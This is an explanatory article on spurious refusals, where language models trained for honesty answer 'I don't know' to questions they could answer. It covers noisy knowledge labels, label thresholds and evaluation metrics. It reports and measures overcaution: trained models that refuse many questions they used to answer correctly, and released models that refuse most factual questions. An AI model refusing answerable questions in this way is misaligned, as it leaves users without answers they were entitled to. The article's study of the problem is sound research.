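# Spurious refusals of answerable questions caused by noisy knowledge labels

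## How a model is taught to say it does not know

A spurious refusal is a language model's reply of "I don't know" to a question it would have answered well enough. Such refusals are a side effect of honesty training, which developers use against hallucination, the production of fluent but false answers to questions beyond what a model has learned. Honesty training uses a large set of questions, some paired with an answer and the rest with a refusal, to teach the model to decline questions it would get wrong. Developers usually sort the questions by asking the model each one several times and counting the correct answers, but that count is a noisy guide to what the model can do. When an answerable question is wrongly paired with a refusal, training teaches the model to refuse that question and others like it.

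In an invented example, a researcher asks a model ten times who composed the opera *Fidelio*. Seven replies correctly name Beethoven, and three name someone else. The researcher counts a question as known only if all ten replies are correct, so this one enters the training set with a refusal as its target. After training, the model responds "I don't know" when a user asks who composed *Fidelio*, although before training it would have given the right name seven times in ten.

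The trained model also refuses questions that nobody marked for refusal. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open chat model from 2023, in this way and tested it on trivia questions held out from the training set. For 19.24 percent of the test questions, the trained model refused to answer even though the original model had answered correctly ten times out of ten.

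### From one question to one training example

A researcher first samples *m* answers to the same question from the model, usually at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls randomness. At 0 the model gives its most likely reply every time, and at 1 it samples replies in proportion to their probability. A grader then marks each answer right or wrong. The grader may be a string match, which checks whether the reference answer appears in the reply, or a second language model.

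If *k* of the *m* answers are correct, the sampled accuracy is *k*/*m*. This estimates the true accuracy, *p*, which is the probability that one answer sampled from the model to this question is correct. The true accuracy is not observed directly, and it may change with the model, the wording of the question or the sampling settings. With ten samples, the estimate can take only eleven values: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

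The next step compares each question's sampled accuracy with a cut-off, the label threshold τ. Questions at or above τ get the knowledge label "known", and the rest get "unknown". The training target is a correct answer for a known question and a stock refusal sentence for an unknown one.

The label "known" describes how a model behaves. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) use the accuracy of a model's answers as a stand-in for its knowledge, which researchers cannot see. They note that a model may fail on a reworded version of a question it otherwise answers correctly, and conclude that it is more practical to ask whether a model can answer a given question than whether it has the underlying fact. This is reasonable, but it means that a lucky guess counts as evidence of knowledge, and that a fact the model holds but retrieves unreliably can count as unknown.

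*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler version of the pipeline, R-Tuning, which asks each question once and sorts the questions by whether that single answer is correct. This amounts to *m* = 1. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), a study of models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, still uses R-Tuning as one of two refusal-training methods chosen for their broad adoption.

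*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to single claims as well as whole questions. The researchers break each training response into claims and write five probing questions for every claim that depends on factual knowledge. They sample two answers to each probe from the base model. A claim counts as known if at least two probes produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one. A second model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, and it may turn the response into a refusal if too little remains. Becker and colleagues report that most of the trained model's refusals were on subjects about which an ordinarily trained model hallucinated, though some were on well-known subjects.

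### Two thresholds, 0.1 and 1.0

Most later work builds on two set-ups, published in December 2023 and January 2024. Both used Llama 2 chat models and TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with short answers. Both drew ten samples per question at temperature 1, but they set the threshold for counting a question as known at opposite ends of the scale.

Yang and colleagues set τ = 0.1, so a question counted as known if one in ten of the model's answers was correct. They said this was to encourage the model to answer whenever it had some ability to do so. They trained on 8,000 questions from a pool balanced between those the model got right and those it got wrong at temperature 0. The target reply for a known question was one of the model's own correct replies, picked at random, and for an unknown question it was always "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question."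 In both training and testing, they told the model in the prompt that such a reply was acceptable.

Cheng and colleagues set τ = 1.0, so one wrong answer in ten was enough to label a question unknown. They chose the value for simplicity and describe a high threshold as conservative and a low one as aggressive. Their labelled set was far larger, with close to 79,000 training questions. Targets for known questions were again the model's own correct replies, and the stock refusal included the words "beyond the scope of my knowledge". They graded by string match, citing earlier work in which that method agreed with human graders about 90 percent of the time on part of TriviaQA. Under this rule, 54.95 percent of the test questions were labelled unknown for Llama-2-7b-chat.

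Suppose the model answers a question correctly in four of ten samples. Under τ = 0.1 the question is labelled known and training pushes the model to answer it, but under τ = 1.0 the same samples make it unknown and training pushes the model to refuse. Each label is correct under its own threshold. The two thresholds give the same label only when all ten answers are wrong, which makes the question unknown, or all ten are right, which makes it known.

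Yang and colleagues also tried a variant without a threshold, called Multisample. Each of the ten sampled answers becomes its own training example, and a refusal replaces each wrong one. A question with nine correct answers then contributes nine examples of answering and one of refusing. The training data thus reflects the proportion of correct answers instead of a single known-or-unknown label, but the one refusal still trains the model to refuse a question it nearly always gets right.

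### How the label enters training

Researchers train a model on these labels in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters to make a given target reply to each question more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses preference pairs, each containing a question, a chosen reply and a rejected reply, and raises the likelihood of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) explains that DPO measures both likelihoods against a reference model, normally the SFT model from which training started, and that a separate setting controls how far the new model may move from that reference.

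Cheng and colleagues used both methods in sequence. They first fine-tuned the model on half of the labelled questions as a warm-up. They then sampled several replies from the warmed-up model to each question in the other half, and built the pairs from those replies according to the label:

- For a known question, the chosen reply is a correct answer and the rejected reply is the refusal.
- For an unknown question, the chosen reply is the refusal and the rejected reply is a wrong answer.

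The refusal appears in every pair, and the label alone determines whether it is preferred or rejected. The *Fidelio* question was labelled unknown, so its pair ranks the refusal above a wrong composer and doesn't include the correct answer. If the question had been labelled known, the pair would have ranked "Beethoven" above the refusal. The label comes from samples of the original model, but the replies in the pair come from the model after its warm-up.

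After DPO alone, Cheng and colleagues' model sometimes could not produce the refusal sentence properly at τ = 1.0, so they added an SFT term on the chosen replies, with a weight of 0.01. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025), which teaches retrieval-based models to abstain, also combines DPO with SFT, because in its experiments DPO tended to suppress the rejected reply more than it improved the chosen one. Preference training of this kind has since been applied to models that read images. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it with the aim of reducing the excess refusals that often follow SFT alone.

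### When a refusal is spurious

Whether the model should have answered the question about *Fidelio* depends on how much harm a wrong name does. A simple scoring rule makes this exact. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a refusal earn 0, and an error cost *c* points. A model that answers a question with true accuracy *p* can expect to score

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) = (1 + *c*)*p* − *c*.

A refusal scores 0 for certain, so answering pays when the expression is above 0, which happens exactly when

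*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, derive the rule in this form for reinforcement learning, where the points are the rewards that drive training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) the same rule runs in the other direction, as a proposal for fairer tests. The test-setter picks a confidence target *t*, tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and charges *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

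An error cancels *c* correct answers, so the accuracy threshold for answering is 1/2 when *c* = 1 and 9/10 when *c* = 9. The following table applies both values of *c* and assumes, for simplicity, that true accuracy equals sampled accuracy on each question.

| Correct answers in ten | Label at τ = 0.1 | Label at τ = 1.0 | Expected score of answering, *c* = 1 | Expected score of answering, *c* = 9 |
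|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | known | unknown | −0.8 | −8 |
| 4 | known | unknown | −0.2 | −5 |
| 7 | known | unknown | +0.4 | −2 |
| 9 | known | unknown | +0.8 | 0 |
| 10 | known | known | +1 | +1 |

Given a stated penalty *c* for a wrong answer, a refusal is spurious if the model's true accuracy on the question, *p*, is above *c*/(1 + *c*). For the *Fidelio* question, *p* is about 0.7. At *c* = 1, refusing loses 0.4 points on average and is spurious. At *c* = 9, refusing saves 2 points on average and is the right reply. The same refusal could therefore reasonably be considered spurious in a trivia app and correct in a tool for checking drug doses.

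The more common term is over-refusal, which Zhu and colleagues use for the refusal of questions that a model "could have correctly answered". This definition doesn't account for the harm a wrong answer might do. Refusing a question that the model gets right one time in ten could count as over-refusal, even though few users would want the model to try if errors did any damage.

The rule also shows what penalty for errors each of the two original thresholds implies. If sampled accuracy measured *p* perfectly, τ = 0.1 would suit a user for whom an error does one ninth as much harm as a correct answer does good. No finite penalty *c* corresponds to τ = 1.0, since *c*/(1 + *c*) approaches 1 without reaching it. Even a threshold of 0.99 implies that one error cancels 99 correct answers. Neither paper derives its threshold from a penalty, though Yang and colleagues note that users who put trustworthiness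 first can raise the threshold, and Cheng and colleagues describe the choice as one between truthfulness and helpfulness.

Spurious refusals can therefore come from a threshold that is too strict for the model's users, even when every label is accurate by that threshold. The *Fidelio* refusal is of this kind for a user with *c* = 1, and a lower τ would prevent it. A false unknown is a different fault, in which a question is labelled unknown although the model's true accuracy on it is above the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a model with *p* = 0.6 might happen to give only four correct answers in ten. Choosing τ to match the user's *c* does not correct this error, which comes from the measurement of *p*.

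The scoring rule simplifies by treating all errors as equally bad and all refusals as harmless. He and colleagues also caution that it describes an ideal policy. A trained model may not follow that policy, and its own uncertainty may not match its real chance of being right. The rule is still more informative than plain accuracy, the measure behind most popular benchmarks. Plain accuracy sets *c* = 0, which puts the threshold for answering at zero and makes every refusal a loss whenever the model has any chance of guessing correctly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* concludes that when the threshold is unstated, no single model can be best for everyone unless it is always correct.

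## Measuring prudence and over-conservativeness

If accuracy drops after honesty training, the model may be making more mistakes or may just be answering less often. Researchers therefore ask the model the same test questions before and after training and compare the replies. Yang and colleagues sort the replies into three types. A reply with a phrase such as "I'm not able to" is a refusal. Any other reply is correct if it contains the reference answer and wrong if it doesn't. Three types before training and three after give nine combinations, which they number from 1 to 9.

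The table below shows the nine cells with counts from an invented test of 1,000 questions. The original model answered 700 questions correctly and 300 wrongly, and refused none.

| | Correct before | Wrong before | Refused before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct after** | cell 1: 560 | cell 2: 30 | cell 3: 0 |
| **Wrong after** | cell 4: 35 | cell 5: 90 | cell 6: 0 |
| **Refused after** | cell 7: 105 | cell 8: 180 | cell 9: 0 |

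The over-conservativeness score is the share of refusals among the questions that the original model answered correctly:

cell 7 / (cells 1 + 4 + 7) = 105/700 = 15%.

The prudence score covers the questions that the original model did not answer correctly and the trained model still doesn't. It is the share of these that the trained model refuses:

(cells 8 + 9) / (cells 5 + 6 + 8 + 9) = 180/270 = 66.7%.

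The honesty score averages prudence with the complement of over-conservativeness:

½ × (66.7% + 85%) = 75.8%.

A model that never refuses scores 0 on both prudence and over-conservativeness, and a model that refuses everything scores 100 on both, so each has an honesty score of 50 percent. To score higher, a model has to refuse a larger share of the questions it used to get wrong than of those it used to get right.

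The average also gives errors a weight relative to correct answers, although nobody chose that weight. In the example, replacing one wrong answer with a refusal raises prudence by 1/270, while replacing one correct answer with a refusal raises over-conservativeness by 1/700. Avoiding one error therefore makes up for losing about 2.6 correct answers. This ratio depends on how many questions the original model got right, so it differs between models.

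None of the three scores measures forgetting. If another 200 questions moved from cell 1 to cell 4, accuracy would fall from 59 to 39 percent, but all three scores would stay the same. Yang and colleagues leave out cell 4 deliberately, because training can damage a model's abilities without making it dishonest, and they report accuracy separately. A reply that includes both a refusal phrase and the right answer, such as "I'm not able to say for certain, but it was Beethoven", counts as correct when they measure accuracy and as a refusal when they measure over-conservativeness. They found few such replies.

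### One answer as the test of knowledge

The "before" columns depend on a single temperature-0 reply to each question, which is a poor guide to true accuracy. Suppose a model is guessing among several composers and gives the right name a 30 percent probability, slightly more than any other. Its temperature-0 reply is then likely to be correct, so the question is counted in the first column as one the model knew. If the trained model refuses it, over-conservativeness rises, even though a user who considers a wrong answer as bad as a correct one is good would prefer the refusal.

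Lucky guesses can distort the score a good deal. Suppose the model guessed the correct answers to 100 of the 700 questions in the first column and knew the answers to the other 600. If the trained model refuses 60 of the guessed questions and 45 of the known ones, over-conservativeness is still 105/700, or 15 percent, but the rate on the known questions is 45/600, or 7.5 percent.

A model looks more prudent than it is when a question it can often answer is labelled as unknown. If the right name has a probability of 40 percent and one wrong name has 45 percent, the temperature-0 reply is likely to be wrong. A later refusal then counts towards prudence, even though two in five sampled replies would have been right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses half a point, answering from a sample would have earned 0.1 points on average.

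Yang and colleagues also used different rules for training and testing. Their training threshold was 0.1, so a question that the model answered correctly in two samples out of ten was labelled known, even though the model's temperature-0 reply may well have been wrong. If the trained model answers that question, as it was trained to, and gets it wrong again, its prudence score falls.

They partly avoided the problem by building two test sets of 1,000 questions each. They report prudence on the first set, which asks about scientific papers published in 2023 that the model could not have seen. They report over-conservativeness on the second, which contains questions that the model wrote itself and very likely knew the answers to, all of which the original model answered correctly. The labels in both sets are fairly reliable, but the sets leave out questions that the model answers correctly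 only some of the time, whose labels are most likely to be wrong.

### The TRUTHFUL rate

Cheng and colleagues give each test question a knowledge label and compare it with what the trained model does. They sort the results into four "knowledge quadrants":

- The model answers correctly ("I know I know").
- The model refuses a question labelled unknown ("I know I don't know").
- The model refuses a question labelled known ("I don't know I know").
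- The model answers wrongly ("I don't know I don't know").

The TRUTHFUL rate is the share of all questions that fall in the first two quadrants. An answer counts if it is correct, whatever the label, but a refusal counts only if the label is "unknown".

The test labels come from the same all-ten-correct rule as the training labels, so a refusal counts as truthful even if the original model answered the question correctly nine times in ten. A model that would still answer such a question correctly 90 percent of the time raises its expected TRUTHFUL rate by refusing, because a refusal always counts as truthful and an answer counts only when it is correct. The TRUTHFUL rate therefore can't detect that the refusal is spurious.

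The same replies can get quite different rates under different labels. In the example of 1,000 questions, suppose the label is "known" whenever the original model's one answer was correct. The TRUTHFUL rate is then 560 + 30 + 180 out of 1,000, or 77 percent. Suppose the stricter ten-sample rule then moves 200 of the 700 "known" questions to "unknown", and the trained model had refused 60 of those 200. The rate rises to 83 percent because those 60 refusals now count as truthful.

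A model that refuses every question is a useful check on the TRUTHFUL rate, because its score equals the share of questions labelled unknown. On TriviaQA, that score is 54.95 percent, well below the score of any method Cheng and colleagues tried. On Natural Questions, a harder set drawn from Google searches, it is 75.35 percent. Their best trained model reached only 72.30 percent on that set, so it would have scored higher on this measure by refusing every question.

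The third quadrant is closer to over-conservativeness, but it is measured as a share of all test questions. For the fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, that share is 19.24 percent. Only 45.05 percent of the questions had the label "known", so the model refused about 43 percent of the questions it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning. Even this figure leaves out refusals of questions that the original model got right eight or nine times in ten.

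### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

Zhu and colleagues object that labels taken from the original model go out of date, since training changes which questions a model can answer. Their Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS) is a single number meant to balance honesty against helpfulness. It needs no labels for individual questions because it uses only the overall rates of correct and wrong answers before and after training.

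Each model is a point on a graph, with its correct rate on one axis and its error rate on the other. Let the original model be at (*C*₀, *W*₀) and the trained model at (*C*, *W*). A perfect model is at (1, 0). The score compares the area of the triangle formed by the origin, the original model and the trained model with the area of the triangle that a perfect model would form. Twice the first area is *C* × *W*₀ − *W* × *C*₀, which is negative if the trained model has a worse ratio of correct to wrong answers than the original. Twice the second area is *W*₀. Dividing one by the other gives

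THS = *C* − *W* × (*C*₀/*W*₀).

This is the scoring rule from the previous section, with the penalty *c* for a wrong answer set to the original model's ratio of correct to wrong answers. The original model and a model that refuses everything always score 0. A model that refuses questions at random also scores 0, because its correct and wrong answers fall by the same proportion.

The accuracy threshold for answering, *c*/(1 + *c*), becomes *C*₀/(*C*₀ + *W*₀), which is the original model's accuracy on the questions it answered. A model that started at 50 percent gains by answering any question it has a better than even chance of getting right, while one that started at 90 percent needs a better than 90 percent chance. The scores of two models with different starting accuracies therefore penalize errors differently, and neither penalty necessarily matches the harm an error does to the user.

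In the example, *C*₀/*W*₀ is 7/3. The trained model answers 59 percent of the questions correctly and 12.5 percent wrongly, so its THS is 0.59 − 0.125 × 7/3, or about 0.30. The score has risen from 0 to 0.30 while correct answers have fallen from 70 to 59 percent.

The same thing happens in published results. Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse, using the multiple-choice test MMLU. Their own method had a THS of 34.0 on a scale of 100, against 20.4 for training on correctness labels alone. It gave fewer wrong answers (9.6 percent against 21.6) but also fewer correct ones (53.3 percent against 63.9). This trade benefits users only if a wrong answer harms them more than about 0.88 times as much as a correct answer helps them.

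THS uses totals, so a mistaken label on one test question cannot affect it, but grading errors can. If the grader wrongly rejected one in twenty correct answers, both before and after training, the score in the example would fall from 0.30 to 0.25.

Zhu and colleagues support their score with counterexamples to the older ones. They imagine an original model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 50 wrongly, and four trained versions that they rank from worst to best:

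- Model 1 keeps 30 of the correct answers, gets 10 of those questions wrong and refuses 10. Of the questions first answered wrongly, it gets 10 wrong again and refuses 40.
- Model 2 keeps 25 of the correct answers, gets 10 of those questions wrong and refuses 15. Of the questions first answered wrongly, it now gets 5 right, gets 5 wrong and refuses 40.
- Model 3 keeps all 50 correct answers and refuses the other 50 questions.
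- Model 4 answers all 100 questions correctly.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Honesty score | TRUTHFUL rate | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.800 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 55 | 0.794 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zhu and colleagues report an honesty score of 0.8 for model 1 and 0.75 for model 2, and conclude that the measure favours the worse model, since model 2 gives as many correct answers and fewer wrong ones. But their own counts give the two models the same score, which is still a weakness because model 2 makes fewer errors. The honesty score also doesn't distinguish model 3 from model 4, although model 4 answers twice as many questions correctly. The TRUTHFUL rates in the table follow Cheng and colleagues' definition, with the original model's answers as labels.

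The counterexamples show that the honesty score ranks models poorly overall, but they are weaker evidence against the over-conservativeness score, which is one of its components. Model 2 refuses 15 questions that the original model answered correctly, while model 1 refuses 10, and the over-conservativeness score reflects this difference. The loss doesn't appear in THS because the five questions that model 2 newly answers correctly offset its five extra refusals.

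### Making a model answer what it refused

Before-and-after comparisons rely on what the original model could do. Counting spurious refusals directly would require knowing which of the refused questions the trained model could have answered, and we can't tell this from a refusal. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, where they treat honesty as a classification problem in which the model sorts questions into those it can and can't answer. Precision is the share of answered questions that the model gets right, which is easy to measure. Recall is the share of answerable questions that the model answers. They argue that recall can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many refused questions the model would have got right. They add that models differ in how many questions they can answer, so each faces a different classification task and their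 results aren't comparable.

They propose a "reliability" score instead, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, α points for a refusal and nothing for an error. A user picks α between 0 and 1 according to how much errors matter. Answering then pays when true accuracy is above α, so α does the same work as *c*/(1 + *c*) in the scoring rule. For their headline figure, however, Xu and colleagues set α equal to the share of questions the model answers. The score then simplifies to

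accuracy + answer rate × (1 − answer rate).

At a given accuracy, this score is highest when the model refuses half of the questions. It therefore also ranks model 1, which answers 50 of 100 questions, slightly above model 2, which answers 45.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) addresses the objection about recall by testing each model twice. In the first pass, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, it gets only the questions it refused, with a prompt that requires an answer and includes ten example questions with answers. If it still refuses, it is marked wrong. Every question then has a graded answer from the same model, including the ones it declined at first.

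In the example of 1,000 questions, the trained model answered 715, 590 of them correctly, and refused 285. Suppose it gets 90 of the refused questions right when forced to answer. Recall is then 590/(590 + 90), or 87 percent, and precision is 590/715, or 83 percent. Those 90 questions could be 80 of the 105 in cell 7 and 10 of the 180 in cell 8. The over-conservativeness score would then include 25 refusals of questions the model got wrong when forced to answer, and the prudence score would count as prudent 10 refusals of questions it got right.

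Pan and colleagues use the two passes to compute the Refusal Index, which is the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model refuses and the probability that it would be wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse a harder question than an easier one, and 0 means its probability of refusing shows no overall tendency to rise or fall with difficulty.

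One reply per pass doesn't reveal how likely the model is to refuse a question or get it wrong, so they estimate the correlation between these probabilities from four counts. These are the questions refused and the questions answered in the first pass, each split into right and wrong. They assume that each question has two normally distributed quantities, a tendency to be refused and a tendency to be answered wrongly. The model refuses when the first is above a cut-off and errs when the second is above another. They find the correlation ρ between the two that best fits the counts, then convert it to a rank correlation, the Refusal Index, with the formula (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2). In the example, the counts are 195 refused and wrong, 90 refused and right, 125 answered and wrong, and 590 answered and right, which give a ρ of about 0.72 and a Refusal Index of about 0.70.

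The evaluation covered 16 models on five datasets, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models such as Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. All were used as released, without further training to refuse. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Model family was the best predictor of the index, which had little relation to size or accuracy. The Claude models and most Qwen models did better than their accuracy would suggest, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models did worse.

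Prompting a model to be more cautious made it refuse more but did not make it much better at choosing what to refuse. For five models that answered SimpleQA under four prompts of increasing caution, the index varied by an average of 9 percent of its mean, compared with 19 to 47 percent for the other measures. Documents supplied with the question made a larger difference. The average index for five open models was 0.56 when the documents supported a false statement, 0.32 when they lacked the answer and 0.24 when they contradicted each other.

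There are reasons for caution about the index. Pan and colleagues note that it needs more questions than simpler scores to give a stable result, and that it applies to short factual questions and to models that will follow an instruction to answer. Their 95 percent interval for Gemma-3-12B on SimpleQA, −0.07 to 0.19, doesn't contain their estimate of 0.25. Across eight test settings, the index ranked models less consistently than the plain rate of correct answers did, with an agreement of 0.47 against 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its advantage appeared only after they statistically removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate.

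A model with a high index can still make many spurious refusals, because the index measures the order in which a model refuses questions, not how many it refuses. Claude 3.5 Haiku shares the highest index on SimpleQA, yet it refused 93 percent of the questions. Pan and colleagues don't report what share of its refused questions each model got right when forced to answer, but their formulas allow a rough estimate. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 9 percent of the questions correctly and refused 85 percent, with an index of 0.52. Those figures imply that it would get about 27 percent right if it had to answer everything, including about one in five of the questions it refused.

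Some of those refusals would not be spurious, because the forced answer is a single reply at temperature 0.7 and some of the correct ones will be lucky guesses. A developer could estimate the model's true accuracy on each refused question by forcing several answers, then compare that estimate with *c*/(1 + *c*) for the intended users.

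## How often sampling marks a known question as unknown

A count of correct answers can understate what a model knows because of random or systematic error. In only ten draws, a model may happen to get a question wrong more often than it usually would. Drawing more answers reduces this random error, but it doesn't correct systematic errors, which occur when the grader rejects valid answers, the prompt suits the question badly, or sampling rarely brings out something the model has learned.

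Nobody can observe true accuracy directly, so rates of random error have to come from calculation. Researchers have measured some of the systematic errors, mostly on small open models. (A label that was right when the researcher assigned it can also become wrong later, as training changes what the model can answer.)

### Bad luck in ten draws

If each sampled answer is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the number of correct answers *k* among *m* draws follows the binomial distribution:

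P(*k*) = C(*m*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*m* − *k*),

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* draws out of *m*. A question gets the label "unknown" when *k* is below τ*m*, so the chance of that label is the sum of P(*k*) over all such values of *k*. With ten draws, the sum is simple at both ends of the scale. At τ = 0.1 only *k* = 0 leads to "unknown", which has probability (1 − *p*)^10. At τ = 1.0 everything except ten correct answers does, which has probability 1 − *p*^10. At τ = 0.5 the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *k* = 4.

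The table gives the chance that a question gets the label "unknown" from ten draws.

| True accuracy *p* | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 85% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 38% | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | under 0.1% | 17% | 99% |
| 0.7 | under 0.1% | 5% | 97% |
| 0.8 | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 65% |
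| 0.95 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 40% |
| 0.99 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 10% |

At τ = 0.1, a model with a true accuracy of *p* = 0.2 on a question has an 11 percent chance of answering wrong ten times in a row, which would label the question unknown. At τ = 0.5, sampling marks a question with *p* = 0.6 as unknown 17 percent of the time.

Under a strict definition, the all-correct rule in the last column can't produce a false unknown, because no true accuracy is above 1.0. But a user for whom one error cancels out nine correct answers would want the model to answer whenever *p* is above 0.9, and the rule labels a question with *p* = 0.95 "unknown" 40 percent of the time. In practice the rule acts as a gradual cut-off around *p* = 0.93, where the two labels are about equally likely. The rule τ = 0.1 has a similar cut-off around *p* = 0.07.

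By the same formula, ten wrong answers prove little. If *p* were 0.26, all ten answers would still be wrong about 5 percent of the time, so zero correct in ten is compatible with any true accuracy up to about 26 percent (a one-sided 95 percent bound). The bound is 45 percent with five draws and 3 percent with a hundred.

### The share of wrong labels in a whole set

The share of "unknown" labels that are wrong depends on how many questions there are at each level of true accuracy, *p*. The simplest assumption is that *p* is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose also that a question should count as known if *p* is at least 0.5, and that the researcher draws ten answers per question and sets τ at 0.5.

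If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, all eleven counts of correct answers from 0 to 10 are equally common. Among the questions with exactly *k* correct answers, the share with *p* of at least 0.5 equals the chance of getting at most *k* heads in eleven tosses of a fair coin.

| Correct answers in ten | Share of these questions with *p* ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 11% |
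| 4 | 27% |

The average of the five rows, before rounding, is 8.5 percent, so about one "unknown" label in twelve would be wrong through chance alone. Nine-tenths of those errors fall on questions with three or four correct answers, so leaving a gap between the thresholds for "known" and "unknown" lowers the figure. Chance also causes the opposite error. In the same example, 15 percent of the "known" labels belong to questions with *p* below 0.5, partly because five correct answers in ten are enough for that label.

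The 8.5 percent is a share of the refusal examples. A developer may care more about what share of answerable questions end up among them, and the two figures can differ greatly. The next table keeps the even spread and ten draws but varies the threshold. For τ = 1.0, a question counts as known if *p* is at least 0.9.

| Label threshold | Questions that should count as known | Share of "unknown" labels that are wrong | Share of known questions labelled "unknown" |
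|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | *p* ≥ 0.1 | 31% | 3% |
| 0.5 | *p* ≥ 0.5 | 8.5% | 8% |
| 1.0 | *p* ≥ 0.9 | 4% | 38% |

At τ = 0.1, almost a third of the "unknown" labels are wrong. But few questions get that label, and nearly three-quarters of those wrongly given it have a true accuracy between 0.1 and 0.2, where most users would be glad of a refusal. Only 4 percent of the all-correct rule's "unknown" labels are wrong, but the rule pairs a refusal with 38 percent of the questions that the model answers correctly at least nine times in ten.

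Sampling more answers reduces the share of wrong "unknown" labels, but slowly. With τ = 0.5 and an even spread, the share falls from 25 percent with one sampled answer to 8.5 percent with ten and 3.5 percent with a hundred.

Real questions are seldom spread evenly. Models tend to get some questions wrong almost every time and others right almost every time, so the distribution of *p* is U-shaped. Suppose 40 percent of questions have *p* = 0, another 40 percent have *p* = 1 and the remaining 20 percent are spread evenly between. Only the last group can get a wrong label, so the share of "unknown" labels that are wrong falls from 8.5 to 1.6 percent. Among questions with four correct answers, the share stays at 27 percent, because they all come from the evenly spread group. The overall share is higher when many questions have a middling *p*. If every *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.7, about 22 percent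 of the "unknown" labels are wrong.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reports how many of five sampled answers to each question were correct for Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, as judged by a larger model. On HaluEval, a set of general questions, 48 percent of questions had no correct answers, 12 percent had five, and between 9 and 13 percent had each count in between. On SciQ, a set of science questions, 14 percent had none and 41 percent had five. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the distribution had only one peak, with 67 percent at zero and under 2 percent at five.

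The HaluEval counts allow a more realistic estimate than the even spread does. A beta distribution, a standard curve for probabilities, matches all six shares to within a percentage point when its parameters are 0.26 and 0.57. If a researcher drew ten answers per question from that spread and set τ at 0.5, about 2.6 percent of the "unknown" labels would be wrong, and about 6 percent of the questions with *p* of at least 0.5 would be mislabeled. The first figure is well below the 8.5 percent for the even spread because questions the model almost never answers correctly enlarge the "unknown" set. The share of answerable questions lost hardly changes. Both figures are calculated from a measured spread, not observed directly, and they assume that the judge graded every answer correctly.

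### Graders that reject valid answers

A grader's mistakes enter the count directly. Suppose it accepts a share *s* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. As the number of draws grows, the sampled accuracy settles at

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

instead of at *p*. Take a question with *p* = 0.6 and a grader that misses a quarter of the correct answers but never accepts a wrong one. The sampled accuracy then settles at 0.45. With τ = 0.5, the chance of the label "unknown" changes as follows:

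| Answers drawn | Perfect grader | Grader that misses a quarter of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 50% |
| 100 | 2% | 82% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | over 99.9% |

With a perfect grader, more draws make the wrong label less likely. With the faulty one they make it almost certain.

This example assumes that the grader misses correct answers at random, but its misses are often correlated. If the reference answer for the *Fidelio* question were "Ludwig van Beethoven" and the model always replied "Beethoven", a string match would reject every reply. The model's sampled accuracy would be 0 although its true accuracy was 1, and the question would count as unknown at any threshold. Under the all-correct rule, even a grader that randomly misses only one correct answer in twenty has a 40 percent chance of marking a question unknown after ten draws when the model always answers it correctly.

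Cheng and colleagues cite agreement between their string match and human graders of about 90 percent on TriviaQA and more than 80 percent on Natural Questions. These rates don't separate valid answers that the string match rejected from wrong answers that it accepted, and of these two errors, only the first causes false unknowns. If a model were right 60 percent of the time and every disagreement were a rejected valid answer, 90 percent agreement would mean that the string match missed one correct answer in six.

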